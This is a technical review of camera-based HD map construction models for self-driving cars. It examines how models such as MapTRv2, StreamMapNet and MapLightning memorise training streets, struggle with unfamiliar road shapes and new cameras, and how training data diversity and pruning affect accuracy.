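The other choice is MapTRv2's extra training signal from lidar depth measurements. On the original nuScenes split, adding it to a basic version of the model raised the score by 3.2 points. On the near split, it added 0.6 points on nuScenes and nothing on Argoverse 2. A gain of 0.6 is hard to distinguish from noise, because two combinations of ordinary training settings gave 26.5 and 27.2 on the same data. Depth seemed to help alongside MapTRv2's two other extra signals, which train the network to mark map elements in the images and in the top-down grid. Removing depth from the full set lowered the score by 1.2 points on nuScenes and 1.6 on Argoverse 2. A team with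 lidar on its recording cars therefore has a weak reason to keep the depth signal, but shouldn't expect the improvement seen on the original split.

The ranking of the four models mostly held. On nuScenes, the order on the test set is the same for both splits. On Argoverse 2, StreamMapNet moved up from third on the original split to second on the near split and first on the city split. A developer who chose by the original Argoverse 2 scores would have picked MapTRv2, which is only 1.1 points behind StreamMapNet in new cities. MapTR also beat StreamMapNet on the original split, but is 4.8 points behind it in new cities.

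### MapLightning and other recent models

The best camera-only scores on the near split are 35.3 on nuScenes and 63.3 on Argoverse 2. They belong to MapLightning, the model without a top-down grid that Zheng and colleagues published in October 2026. The learned vectors it uses instead are called "map tokens" and have no fixed position on the ground. On nuScenes the model works as follows:

1. An image encoder turns the pictures from six cameras, at the current moment and three earlier ones, into feature vectors called image tokens.
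2. The network adds learned codes to each image token for the camera, the moment and the position within the picture.
3. It puts the image tokens in one sequence with 1,200 map tokens, or 50 for each camera at each moment.
4. The sequence passes through four layers of self-attention, in which every token can draw on every other. An image patch showing part of a lane divider can pick up information from patches further along the same line.
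5. The network discards the image tokens. A decoder like MapTRv2's then reads the map tokens and outputs lines.

The exchange among image tokens in step 4 was essential. In a variant without it, where map tokens could still read the image tokens, the nuScenes score was 26.4, slightly below MapTRv2's.

Zheng and colleagues compare MapLightning with seven earlier models on the near-split validation sets:

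| Model | Year | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VectorMapNet | 2022 | 14.0 | 32.7 |
| MapTR | 2022 | 19.0 | 48.0 |
| MapTRv2 | 2023 | 26.7 | 53.1 |
| StreamMapNet | 2024 | 26.1 | 50.7 |
| MapTracker | 2024 | 27.5 | 52.7 |
| DAMap | 2025 | 25.5 | 49.7 |
| AugMapNet | 2026 | 27.5 | 52.1 |
| MapLightning | 2026 | 35.3 | 63.3 |

They took VectorMapNet's scores from earlier papers and say that they retrained the other six models. But their scores for MapTR, MapTRv2 and StreamMapNet match those of Lilja and colleagues to the decimal in every class, which would be very unlikely if the models had been retrained. These scores are best treated as the same measurements rather than as a second confirmation.

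About half of MapLightning's lead over MapTRv2 comes from its use of earlier frames. MapLightning scores 30.1 on nuScenes and 58.3 on Argoverse 2 when it uses only the current frame, as MapTRv2 does. These scores are still 3.4 and 5.2 points higher than MapTRv2's.

The new design, MapLightning, is more accurate than MapTRv2 everywhere, but it loses nearly as large a share of its accuracy on new streets. It keeps 45% of its original-split score on nuScenes and 81% on Argoverse 2, compared with 43% and 78% for MapTRv2. Its nuScenes score falls by more points, 42.4 compared with 34.8 for MapTRv2.

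The models published between MapTRv2 and MapLightning show almost no progress on new streets. The best of them leads MapTRv2 by 0.8 points on nuScenes, and none beats it on Argoverse 2. MapTracker's own paper reports 71.3 on the StreamMapNet split of Argoverse 2, 18.6 points above its near-split score. The same difference is only 10.8 points for MapLightning and 8.1 for MapTRv2 in the runs of Hubbertz and colleagues. MapTracker may be less accurate on the near split's streets, or the retraining may not have reached its full accuracy. Retraining it with the full schedule from its own paper would help distinguish the two explanations.

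Other recent camera-only results use the StreamMapNet split. *MambaMap* (2025) reports beating the models it was compared with by at least 3.1 points. On Argoverse 2, *PredMapNet* (2026) beats MapTracker by less than two points, and MapLightning beats it by 2.8. Satellite images make a bigger difference. *ReSMap* (2026), which uses them alongside the cameras, scores 54.9 on a nuScenes split where MapTracker scores 40.3.

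Results for new cities are much rarer. Zheng and colleagues give none for MapLightning. UIGenMap, the model in *Uncertainty-Instructed Structure Injection for Generalizable HD Map Construction*, scores 43.4 on a city-based split of Argoverse 2 with the training cities of fold A, where StreamMapNet scored 42.3 in Lilja and colleagues' experiments. *CityGen* (2026) trains on all of Singapore and tests on all of Boston, but it evaluates object detection, segmentation and planning instead of map lines. *HierDAMap* (2025) includes map lines in its transfer tests between the two cities, but it aims to adapt a model to the new city rather than measure how an unadapted one performs.

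On Argoverse 2, the four older models that Lilja and colleagues tested kept between 73% and 92% of their near-split validation scores in held-out cities. If MapLightning kept the same share, it would score between 46 and 58, but this is a guess. Anyone considering it for a new city would need to test it on the held-out-city folds.

### Reading one results table

Per-class results show more than the averages. These are MapTRv2's scores on Argoverse 2, all from validation sets:

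| Split | Divider | Boundary | Crossing | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.7 | 67.0 | 64.5 | 67.7 |
| Near | 58.4 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 53.1 |
| City A (tested on four smaller cities) | 42.2 | 41.9 | 37.4 | 40.5 |
| City B (tested on Pittsburgh) | 53.4 | 50.9 | 42.0 | 48.8 |
| City C (tested on Miami) | 50.3 | 48.6 | 42.6 | 47.2 |

The three city folds average 45.5, which is 22.2 points below the original split's 67.7. About two thirds of that drop (14.6 points) already appears on new streets in the training cities.

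The *share of accuracy kept* is 45.5 / 67.7, or 67%. It makes models that start from different levels easier to compare, but it can make a weak model look good, so it needs to be reported with the absolute score.

Crossings lose the largest share of their accuracy, averaging 40.7 over the folds and keeping 63% of their original score, compared with 68% for dividers and 70% for boundaries. Crossing scores can also vary a lot between sets of streets. On the near split of nuScenes, MapTRv2 scores 26.5 for crossings on the validation set and 14.8 on the test set, though its overall mean differs by only half a point between the two. A team should check how many crossings its test area contains before relying on the crossing score.

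Fold A has the lowest score, at 40.5, or 60% of the original score. A developer entering one particular city can't count on the average, so 40.5 is a more cautious figure to plan with. A single city may still score below 40.5, because the fold pools four cities.

On nuScenes, accuracy drops by 40.1 points, to 35% of its original level. Crossings are the worst class and fold B is the worst fold. In fold B, which tests on Singapore's One-North district, MapTRv2 scores 13.3 on crossings, compared with 59.1 on the original split.

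## Finding the cause: remembered places, unfamiliar road shapes or different cameras

The clearest sign that a model has memorized a place is a correct map of something hidden from its cameras. In the example from Lilja and colleagues, MapTR drew the hidden side road and lane divider only when it had trained on the original split. MapTR uses only the current images, so it couldn't have relied on earlier ones.

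A model can score well in the places it was trained on and badly elsewhere for several reasons. It may have memorized the training places, the roads elsewhere may have unfamiliar shapes, or the images may come from different cameras. A developer needs to know the cause because the remedies differ. For example, training on more varied roads may help with unfamiliar shapes, but it won't help much if the model misjudges distances because the cameras have changed.

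### Correct maps of hidden ground

A model could predict a single hidden road correctly by luck, since roads tend to continue in predictable ways. Poh and colleagues measured how well models predict hidden ground in general. In each of the NAVSIM scenes on which they had compared the original and geographic splits, they separated visible ground from ground outside the images or behind an obstacle. Hidden ground made up 65% of the map.

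These are the IoU scores of Latent TransFuser, which uses only the current images:

| Map element | Training split | Visible ground | Hidden ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road surface | Original | 0.634 | 0.594 |
| Road surface | Geographic | 0.538 | 0.396 |
| Lane centre lines | Original | 0.245 | 0.263 |
| Lane centre lines | Geographic | 0.106 | 0.073 |

The geographic version was not trained on data from near these places, so its score of 0.396 for hidden road surface shows how well a model can guess without having memorised them. The original version scored 0.594 on hidden road surface, almost as high as on visible ground, and its lane centre lines were slightly more accurate where they were hidden. A model that relied on the camera images would do worse on hidden ground, so these results suggest that the original version remembered the places.

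Some models also copied omissions from the reference map. In one scene, the map left out an area that looked drivable in the images. The models trained on the geographic split drew the area, while those trained on the original split left it out.

Poh and colleagues also found that memorising places raised a model's score near its training drives but had no noticeable effect elsewhere. They compared the two versions of each model on a driving score from 0 to 100. The original version's advantage was largest where one of its training drives had passed within 2 m, and it disappeared beyond about 5 m. For DiffusionDrive, which uses cameras and lidar, the advantage was 6.9 points at places with a training drive within 5 m in the same direction. At other places it was 0.7 points, which could be chance. A baseline model without sensors showed no such pattern. The advantage remained when Poh and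 colleagues trained the models without map labels, so a model can memorise places even if it isn't trained to map them.

Löwens and colleagues reported a contrary result. When they removed Pittsburgh from the training data of a driving model called DrivoR, its score did not drop on a benchmark that includes computer-generated views of recorded scenes. They concluded that memory was unlikely to explain driving scores. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on purely recorded scenes with two other models, and both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point elsewhere. It is still unclear whether memory also helps when the views are computer-generated.

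An experiment by Lilja and colleagues is also strong evidence that mapping models memorize the streets they are trained on. Training MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes streets, for a similar number of steps, raised its validation score by 24.9 points on the original split but barely improved it on the near split. The model learned more about those particular streets from the extra frames, but almost nothing more about streets in general.

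### Measuring how unfamiliar a road is

All these experiments require training a model at least twice. Hubbertz and colleagues developed a method that needs only one trained model, its training data and a validation set. It aims to separate localisation overfitting (recalling a place from training) from geometric overfitting (doing worse on less familiar road shapes).

The method computes two numbers for each validation sample v. The first, d(v), is the distance on the ground to the nearest training sample, as in the overlap checks for data splits. The second, s(v), is the difference in shape between the true map at v and the most similar true map in the training set. A sample can have a large d(v) and a small s(v) because two streets in different cities can have nearly identical maps.

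Comparing two maps requires a distance between two lines. Hubbertz and colleagues use the discrete Fréchet distance instead of the Chamfer distance. The usual illustration is a person walking a dog. The person follows one line and the dog follows the other. Either may stop and wait, but neither may turn back. The Fréchet distance is the shortest leash that lets both reach the end. For two lines P and Q, each a sequence of points:

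F(P, Q) = the minimum, over all valid pairings, of the longest distance between two paired points.

A valid pairing matches first point with first point and last with last, includes every point, and never goes backwards along either line.

The Fréchet distance catches errors that the Chamfer distance can miss, such as a large error on a short stretch. In the earlier example, the last 6 m of a 60 m divider was 4 m to the side. The Chamfer distance was only about 0.4 m, while the Fréchet distance is 4 m.

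The other is a line that passes through the right places in the wrong order. Suppose a road boundary runs 20 m along one side of a narrow traffic island, turns around the end and comes back along the other side, 1 m away. A model predicts a single straight line down the middle. Every point on either line is within about half a metre of the other line, so the Chamfer distance is about 0.5 m and the prediction passes the two looser thresholds. But the true boundary ends back where it started, 20 m from the end of the predicted line, so the Fréchet distance is about 20 m.

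The shape difference s(v) is then calculated in five steps:

1. Take one training sample t. Within each class (dividers, boundaries, crossings), compute the Fréchet distance between every element of v and every element of t. Try both directions of each line and every starting point of each polygon, and keep the smallest result.
2. Pair the elements so that the total distance is as small as possible.
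3. Add a fixed penalty, δ, for each element without a partner.
4. Divide by the number of pairs plus the number of unpaired elements:

   diff(v, t) = (sum of paired distances + δ × unpaired elements) / (pairs + unpaired elements)

5. Repeat for every training sample and keep the smallest value: s(v) = min over t in T of diff(v, t).

For example, suppose the map at v has four elements and the map at t has three. The three matched pairs are 2, 3 and 4 m apart, and the penalty δ for the unmatched element is 10 m. The difference is (2 + 3 + 4 + 10) / 4 = 4.75 m. Because the result depends on δ, teams can compare shape differences only if they use the same penalty.

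The method compares maps by their position and orientation relative to the car, so the same junction approached from another side can count as a different shape. Hubbertz and colleagues also tried a version that shifts and rotates one map to fit the other. On the original nuScenes split, it predicted the model's errors about as well as the version without alignment.

### The two overfitting scores

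Both scores use the median error, M, which is the median Fréchet distance between the true map elements and their best-fitting predictions. M needs no thresholds and works on small groups of samples, where mAP is unreliable. But it does not penalize surplus predictions, so a model that draws many false lines can still have a low M. Teams should report mAP as well.

To measure localisation overfitting, one could simply compare samples close to the training streets with samples far from them. But this would mix two effects. On the original nuScenes split, d(v) and s(v) have a correlation of 0.724, so samples far from the training streets also tend to have less familiar shapes. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together along a perfect straight line, and 0 means that no such straight-line trend exists.) Hubbertz and colleagues deal with this by matching:

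1. Divide the validation samples into a close group, with d(v) of at most 5 m, and a far group with the rest.
2. Pair close samples with far samples that have a similar s(v), and discard pairs whose values differ too much.
3. Check that the two remaining groups have nearly the same distribution of s(v). The criterion is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, below 0.01.
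4. Compute the median error of each matched group and the relative increase:

   O_loc = (M_far − M_close) / M_close

If the median error is 1.6 m close to the training streets and 2.0 m far from them, the score is (2.0 − 1.6) / 1.6 = 0.25, or 25%. A score near zero would mean that the model does equally well on roads of similar shape whether they are close to the training streets or far from them.

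The geometric overfitting score uses only the far group. The software sorts those samples into bins of equal width by s(v), computes the median error in each bin, and fits a straight line through the results. Bins with more samples count for more. The score is the slope of the line:

O_geom = Σ pᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)(Mᵢ − M̄) / Σ pᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)²

Here sᵢ is the mean shape difference in bin i, Mᵢ is the median error, pᵢ is the bin's share of the samples, and s̄ and M̄ are the weighted averages over all bins. With two bins, the formula reduces to the change in error divided by the change in shape difference. If the error is 2.0 m at a shape difference of 8 m and 3.5 m at 18 m, the slope is 1.5 / 10 = 0.15, so each additional metre of shape difference adds 15 cm of error. The paper reports such a slope as 15%.

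Hubbertz and colleagues trained four models: MapTR, MapTRv2 and two relatives called MapQR and MGMap. These are their scores in percent:

| Model | Localisation, nuScenes original | Localisation, Argoverse 2 original | Geometric, nuScenes original | Geometric, nuScenes near | Geometric, Argoverse 2 original | Geometric, Argoverse 2 near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 24.4 | 22.1 | 18.7 | 13.6 | 10.7 | 22.4 |
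| MapTRv2 | 24.7 | 7.3 | 21.2 | 9.8 | 11.2 | 12.0 |
| MapQR | 57.1 | 13.9 | 21.0 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 11.4 |
| MGMap | 33.2 | 22.1 | 24.1 | 14.1 | 10.7 | 23.5 |

The near split has no localisation score because it has too few or no samples close to the training streets. On the original Argoverse 2 split, MapTR and MGMap have identical scores to two decimal places in both columns, which may be a copying error.

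All four models show both kinds of overfitting. MapQR has by far the highest localisation score on nuScenes, but on Argoverse 2 it scores lower than MapTR. MapTRv2's score also differs more than threefold between the datasets. A localisation score therefore depends on both the model and its training data, so a team can't expect the scores in this table to apply to its own recordings.

MapTRv2's score of 24.7% probably understates the share of its accuracy that comes from memory, for two reasons. First, a sample just over 5 m from a training sample counts as far, although most of its map was in the training data. Two map windows 20 m apart on a straight road still share two thirds of their area. Second, the matching tends to discard the clearest cases of memory. A typical close sample has a near-copy of its map in the training set, so its s(v) is close to zero. Few far samples have values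 that low, so many typical close samples have no partner and drop out.

The same partial overlap could inflate the geometric score on the original split. Some far samples have familiar shapes because they include part of the same road as a training sample, and the model may do well on them because it memorized that road. This would explain why all four geometric scores on nuScenes are lower on the near split, where little overlap remains. It doesn't explain Argoverse 2, where the scores are slightly higher on the near split for two models and about twice as high for the other two. The near-split columns are a better measure of how sensitive a model is to unfamiliar shapes. MapTRv2's 9.8% on nuScenes means that its median error rises by about 1 m when a road's shape is 10 m less familiar.

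### What the correlations show about cause

On the original nuScenes split, MapTRv2's error has a correlation of 0.379 with d(v) and 0.568 with s(v). Hubbertz and colleagues report the correlation between error and shape difference for eight combinations of dataset and split, and 0.568 is the highest. The correlation is 0.226 on the near split of nuScenes and 0.433 on the near split of Argoverse 2. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, so shape difference accounts for about 32% of the variation on the original nuScenes split and 5% on the near split. Most of what makes one new street harder than another must be something else, such as traffic, light or worn paint.

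Shape appears to matter more than distance, and a further calculation seems to confirm this. The three correlations for the original nuScenes split can be combined into a partial correlation, which estimates how error relates to distance among samples with equally familiar shapes:

(0.379 − 0.568 × 0.724) / √((1 − 0.568²) × (1 − 0.724²)) ≈ −0.06

The corresponding figure for shape, among samples at equal distance, is about 0.46. One could conclude that memory plays no part.

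That conclusion would be wrong, because a correlation measures how well a straight line fits, and memory helps only within a few metres of a training drive. It helps no more on a street 50 m from the nearest training drive than on one 500 m away. When Hubbertz and colleagues compared matched groups, classing samples only as close or far, they did find an effect. Controlling for shape difference also removes much of the effect of memory, because a road is most certain to have a familiar shape when the same road is in the training data.

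The correlation with shape has a different weakness, which is that unusual roads are often also hard to map. A five-way junction has a large s(v) because few others look like it, but it also has more lines to draw, more vehicles blocking the view and long gaps in the paint. A model could do badly there even after training on hundreds of five-way junctions. The geometric overfitting score can't separate errors caused by a road's rarity from errors caused by its inherent difficulty.

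To establish a cause, a team has to change one thing and keep the rest fixed. Poh and colleagues tested the effect of memory by running two versions of a model on the same scenes, after training only one version on data from nearby. To test the effect of road shapes, a team could add roads of the missing type from another district to the training data and retest on the same streets. If the error on those streets falls more than it does after adding the same amount of ordinary road, unfamiliar shapes were part of the problem.

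### A split by road shape

Hubbertz and colleagues also tested unfamiliar shapes directly by dividing each dataset by road shape instead of location. They linked the samples in a tree that connects similar maps, then cut it at links between very dissimilar ones to form training, validation and test sets with 70%, 15% and 15% of the samples. Only 8.5% of validation samples on nuScenes and 4.7% on Argoverse 2 lie within 5 m of a training sample, although the method doesn't require the sets to cover different places.

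These are MapTRv2's validation results on three splits:

| Dataset | Split | Average shape difference between sets | mAP | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Original | 8.3 m | 61.0 | 1.94 m |
| nuScenes | Near | 14.7 m | 25.0 | 4.07 m |
| nuScenes | By road shape | 21.1 m | 28.4 | 4.17 m |
| Argoverse 2 | Original | 9.0 m | 64.0 | 1.77 m |
| Argoverse 2 | Near | 11.4 m | 49.5 | 2.40 m |
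| Argoverse 2 | By road shape | 26.5 m | 34.1 | 2.59 m |

On Argoverse 2, unfamiliar road shapes reduced mAP much more than new streets did. The score on unfamiliar shapes, 34.1, is below the 40.5 that Lilja and colleagues measured on the hardest held-out-city fold. A model that does well on a test split by location could therefore still perform poorly in a district with an unusual road layout.

The result is less clear-cut than the mAP suggests. On Argoverse 2, mAP was 15 points lower than on the near split, but the median error was only 0.19 m higher. The model may have drawn more false lines, which the median doesn't include, but the published figures aren't enough to tell. On nuScenes, mAP was slightly higher on the split by road shape than on the near split. The split by road shape also puts the most unusual maps in the validation and test sets, so the problem of hard roads applies here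 too. It is most useful as a stress test, and its score shouldn't be used to predict performance in an ordinary new district.

### When the cameras change along with the city

So far, every comparison has used the same cameras for training and testing. But a company entering a new city may also use a new vehicle with different cameras. Researchers have mostly studied camera changes by training on one public dataset and testing on another. Two of these datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, differ in their cities, cameras and labelling, so researchers can't tell from a low score alone which difference caused it.

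Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *GenMapping*, ran such tests with models that label grid cells. They report mIoU, the mean of the IoU scores for dividers, crossings and boundaries, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their model, GenMapping, fell from 40.4 on nuScenes to 10.1 on Argoverse 2, and HDMapNet fell from 35.3 to 3.7. In the opposite direction, from Argoverse 2 to nuScenes, GenMapping fell from 49.1 to 10.4 and HDMapNet from 44.2 to 1.7.

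Other results in the same paper help to separate the causes. All the models below trained on nuScenes or part of it:

| Model | Original split | New streets (StreamMapNet split) | Boston to Singapore | nuScenes to Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSS | 31.9 | 22.3 | 7.9 | 1.8 |
| HDMapNet | 35.3 | 22.2 | not reported | 3.7 |
| GenMapping | 40.4 | 25.0 | 9.7 | 10.1 |

GenMapping's score drops by about 30 points, from 40.4 to 10.1, when it is tested on a different dataset. About half of that drop already appears on new streets in the same cities with the same cameras. Comparing the two scores, as is usually done, therefore overstates the effect of changing datasets, because the 40.4 includes streets that also appear in the training data.

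The third column keeps the cameras fixed and changes the city. GenMapping scored about the same in Singapore with familiar cameras as on Argoverse 2 with unfamiliar ones, while LSS scored 7.9 in Singapore and only 1.8 on Argoverse 2. This suggests that new cameras hurt LSS considerably but GenMapping only a little. The evidence is indirect because the training data also differ. The models tested in Singapore were trained only on Boston, which gave them about half the data and no examples of traffic on the other side of the road. The models tested on Argoverse 2 were trained on all of nuScenes, which includes one American city, and then tested in others. GenMapping also receives an OpenStreetMap map as input, unlike LSS and HDMapNet, which may partly explain its better results.

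Models that output lines did worse still. MapTRv2 fell from 59.9 mAP to 0.0 when it moved from nuScenes to Argoverse 2, and from 64.5 to 0.0 in the opposite direction. New cities can't explain this, since MapTRv2 averages 45.5 mAP in held-out Argoverse 2 cities with the same cameras. A zero suggests that the model misplaces nearly everything, because mAP gives no credit to a line more than 1.5 m off. The cause could be the cameras or a mistake in converting the data, so a team that gets a zero should first check that both datasets use the same axes, units and camera order.

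### Why a new camera shifts the map

The same position in an image corresponds to different places on the road, depending on the camera. Suppose a forward-facing camera sits 1.5 m above a flat road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A lane marking appears in its image 100 pixels below the horizon and 200 pixels left of the centre. The distance ahead is the camera height times the focal length, divided by the pixels below the horizon: 1.5 × 1,000 / 100 = 15 m. The marking is 15 × 200 / 1,000 = 3 m to the left.

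With a focal length of 1,500 pixels, the same image position would correspond to a point 22.5 m ahead and 3 m to the left. With the original lens mounted 2 m above the road, as on a van, it would correspond to a point 20 m ahead and 4 m to the left. A network that has learned the first camera's geometry from examples would draw the line 7.5 m too close in the first case, and 5 m too close and 1 m too far to the right in the second.

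Li, Yang and colleagues argue that this is why earlier models performed poorly. HDMapNet learns the effect of the lens from the training images. LSS uses the camera data in its calculations, but its depth estimates still reflect the cameras it trained on.

Their remedy is flat-ground projection, also known as inverse perspective mapping, which takes the camera geometry out of the learning. For each cell of the top-down grid, the software takes the cell's position (X, Y), assumes a height h, and computes where that point would appear in the image:

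Z × (u, v, 1) = K × E × (X, Y, h, 1)

The matrix E contains the camera's position and angle, the matrix K contains its focal length and image centre, Z is the distance in front of the camera, and (u, v) is the resulting pixel. The software copies the pixel's colour into the cell. This produces a rough top-down photograph of the road, which the network learns from. For a new camera, the numbers in K and E change but the network stays the same.

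This projection misplaces markings on slopes, and it smears cars and kerbs outwards because they stand above the road. To compensate, GenMapping adds a second branch that processes the ordinary images and a third that processes a map from OpenStreetMap. Even so, a score of 10.1 is far too low to be useful in a car. *SemVecNet* (2024) used a related method, which first builds a top-down map of labelled road surface and then turns that map into lines. Its cross-dataset results improved on earlier models, but it needs lidar to place the labels, so a car with only cameras can't use it.

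### Models that don't need camera positions

A model that uses K and E needs accurate values for both. Zheng and colleagues tested this by adding random errors to the camera positions and angles given to the model. On the near split of nuScenes, MapTRv2 fell from 26.7 mAP to 12.8 with the largest angle errors and to 7.5 with the largest position errors. On Argoverse 2, it fell from 53.1 to 28.4 and 23.5, respectively. If a camera mount moves and the camera isn't recalibrated, accuracy could therefore fall as much as it does in a new city. A team that sees a sudden drop should check the calibration before collecting more training data.

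MapLightning was certain to keep its full score in this test, because the test changed only the calibration numbers, which the model never receives. Moving a real camera also changes the images, as *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (2026) points out for driving models. The test therefore shows that MapLightning tolerates errors in the calibration file, but it doesn't show whether the model would tolerate a different camera.

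*FlexMap* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses different cameras more directly. Its model also works without camera positions, but it starts from VGGT, a network that other researchers trained to recover three-dimensional structure from ordinary images. FlexMap keeps VGGT fixed and trains only the parts that turn its features into map lines. It draws a separate map for each camera, from that camera's point of view, so it can work with one camera or six.

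With all six nuScenes cameras, FlexMap scored 44.8 mAP. MapTRv2 scored 54.7 with the true camera positions, but only 13.3 with positions estimated by VGGT, or 30.8 after retraining with such estimates. FlexMap's advantage therefore applies to cars whose camera positions are unknown or unreliable, such as a mixed fleet of private cars that send in recordings. A developer with well-calibrated cars would lose about 10 points by choosing FlexMap over MapTRv2. FlexMap is also slow, processing about two frames per second for six cameras on an RTX 4090 graphics card.

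With only the front camera, FlexMap scored 45.3, while MapTRv2 scored 34.8 even though it was given the true camera position. That is an advantage for FlexMap if a camera fails, although MapTRv2 had trained with all six cameras and wasn't adapted to using one. These scores are calculated separately for each camera's view, so they aren't comparable with ordinary mAP.

Wang and colleagues also report 47.6 mAP on Argoverse 2, which has seven cameras in a different arrangement. This shows that the design works with another set of cameras. They don't report training a model on one dataset and testing it on the other, so it is still unknown how much accuracy FlexMap would keep on a car it has never trained on.

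### Testing the cameras on their own

The cleanest way to measure the effect of cameras is to show a model the same streets through different cameras. In *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) did this by replaying identical scenes with 14 camera arrangements in CARLA, a driving simulator. Five arrangements each change the angles, positions, field of view or number of cameras in a basic set of eight. The others imitate the setups of different vehicles, including a sports car, a fire engine and a heavy lorry.

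They also defined a distance between two camera arrangements. It pairs up the cameras as closely as possible, averages their differences in position, angle and field of view, and adds a penalty if one arrangement has more cameras. Models lost more accuracy as this distance grew, so a manufacturer could use it to estimate which of its vehicles will see the largest loss. The tests covered the detection of objects such as cars and pedestrians, and the loss may differ for map lines. Map lines may be more sensitive, because an error of 1.5 m is enough to make one count as wrong.

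A developer can run a similar experiment with real cars. Suppose a company wants to use a model trained on its old vehicle in its home city on a new vehicle in another city. In each city, it can drive both vehicles along the same streets, choosing home streets that the training drives never covered. If the old vehicle scores 50 mAP at home and 42 in the new city, the change of city lowers the score by 8 points. If the new vehicle scores 35 at home, the change of cameras lowers it by 15 points, and the company should deal with the cameras first. The new vehicle's score in the new city then shows whether the two losses add up, which would give 27, or make each other worse, which would give a lower score.

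## Choosing training data that covers more kinds of road

Training data from places a mapping model hasn't seen helps it on new streets much more than extra images of the same streets do. This affects cost, because recording a drive is cheap compared with making the accurate map that serves as its label.

### More frames or more places

nuScenes has two annotated frames per second, and researchers usually train on those alone. But the dataset also contains the car's position for the frames in between, so software can cut out a true map for them as well. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja and colleagues used these extra frames for the experiment mentioned earlier, which gave MapTRv2 four times as many frames from the same drives. At 50 km/h, the distance between frames drops from about 7 m to less than 2 m. Accuracy rose by up to 24.9 mAP on the original split but by at most 0.7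 on the near split.

The Argoverse 2 results are less clear-cut. Training on every frame instead of every fourth raised MapTRv2's road-boundary score from 63.6 to 67.0 on the original split and from 48.2 to 51.3 on the near split, so the gain was about as large on new streets as on familiar ones. Lilja and colleagues suggest that overlapping frames may act as data augmentation, the common practice of training on slightly altered copies of an image so that the network learns to ignore small changes.

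Adding whole drives seems to help more than adding frames. In *MapGCLR*, Merkert, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) trained MapTRv2 on increasing shares of Argoverse 2, and going from 10% to 40% raised the boundary score by 12.0 points. Using four times as many frames raised it by 3.1 points on the near split. The comparison is rough because the test streets differ and the *MapGCLR* model started from a lower score.

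Their average score over five kinds of map element rose from 6.5 mAP with 2.5% of the data to 13.3 with 5%, 22.0 with 10%, 31.0 with 20% and 39.8 with 40%. Each doubling of the data added 7 to 9 points. If that pattern continues, each further gain of that size will require twice as much labelling as the one before.

### Measuring the variety of road layouts

A count of frames or kilometres doesn't show how many kinds of road a training set contains. Hubbertz and colleagues measure this with the shape difference between two maps, the same quantity they use to find unfamiliar roads. They treat every training sample as a point and link all the points in a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects everything with the smallest total length. The diversity of training set T is that total:

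diversity(T) = sum of diff(i, j) over all links (i, j) in the tree.

For example, suppose a training set has four samples. A and B are views of the same straight road a moment apart, C is a crossroads, and D is a roundabout. The shape differences are:

| Pair | A–B | B–C | A–C | C–D | B–D | A–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.3 m | 8.0 m | 8.2 m | 11.0 m | 14.8 m | 15.0 m |

The tree starts with the shortest link and adds the next shortest in turn, skipping any link between samples that are already connected. This gives A–B, B–C and C–D, for a diversity of 0.3 + 8.0 + 11.0 = 19.3 m. Without B, the tree would be A–C and C–D, with a diversity of 19.2 m, so the second view of the straight road adds only 0.1 m. If the team replaced B with a five-way junction 9 m from C and further from the others, the diversity would be 28.2 m.

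The nuScenes training sets measure 90.2 km for the StreamMapNet split and 80.6 km for the near split. The Argoverse 2 training sets, thinned to two frames per second, measure 97.2 km and 87.3 km. On both datasets, MapTRv2 scores higher on the StreamMapNet split, and Hubbertz and colleagues attribute this to its more varied training set. But the two splits also have different test streets, and those in the StreamMapNet split are slightly closer in shape to the training data.

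The measure explains little of the difference in scores between the datasets. On the StreamMapNet split, Argoverse 2 is only 8% more diverse than nuScenes, but MapTRv2 scores twice as high on it (57.6 compared with 28.5). The measure covers only the shapes of map elements, so a training set could rate as diverse while showing only one style of kerb, one colour of paint and dry weather.

It also needs the true maps, so a team can't apply it directly to streets it hasn't labelled yet. An SD map might roughly show which junction types are missing, but Hubbertz and colleagues leave the choice of new data to future work.

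### Removing near-identical layouts

The same tree can identify redundant samples. Hubbertz and colleagues cluster samples connected by links shorter than a chosen threshold and keep one sample from each cluster. In the example above, a threshold of 1 m would merge A and B, while a threshold of 10 m would also merge C, and the set could lose its only crossroads.

They retrained MapTRv2 after pruning at seven thresholds. These are its validation scores in mAP:

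| Threshold | nuScenes original | nuScenes near | nuScenes StreamMapNet | Argoverse 2 original | Argoverse 2 near | Argoverse 2 StreamMapNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 60.95 | 24.96 | 28.53 | 63.97 | 49.53 | 57.61 |
| 0.1 m | 61.47 | 25.73 | 27.56 | 64.32 | 50.47 | 57.55 |
| 0.2 m | 61.56 | 25.48 | 28.44 | 64.97 | 50.13 | 57.74 |
| 0.5 m | 61.48 | 25.64 | 27.19 | 63.71 | 49.50 | 58.36 |
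| 1 m | 59.71 | 26.46 | 27.95 | 64.22 | 50.18 | 57.88 |
| 2 m | 56.71 | 25.07 | 28.19 | 63.40 | 49.78 | 56.75 |
| 5 m | 48.11 | 23.62 | 25.57 | 59.42 | 46.85 | 54.08 |
| 10 m | 28.50 | 15.59 | 18.10 | 45.72 | 36.35 | 45.45 |

Light pruning raised the score on five of the six splits, by 0.6 to 1.5 points at the best threshold. No threshold helped on the StreamMapNet split of nuScenes. Most of these gains could be luck, because with the half-point variation assumed earlier, the best of seven equally good runs would score about 0.7 points above their true level. The result is strongest on the near split of nuScenes, where five of the seven pruned sets scored higher than the full set, and the best of them kept only 59% of the samples.

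Heavy pruning, at a threshold of 10 m, kept between 6% and 10% of the samples and lowered accuracy everywhere, by 9 to 32 points. This may be partly because clusters can form chains. If each frame of a drive differs from the next by slightly less than the threshold, the whole drive becomes one cluster, even if it starts on a straight road and ends at a junction.

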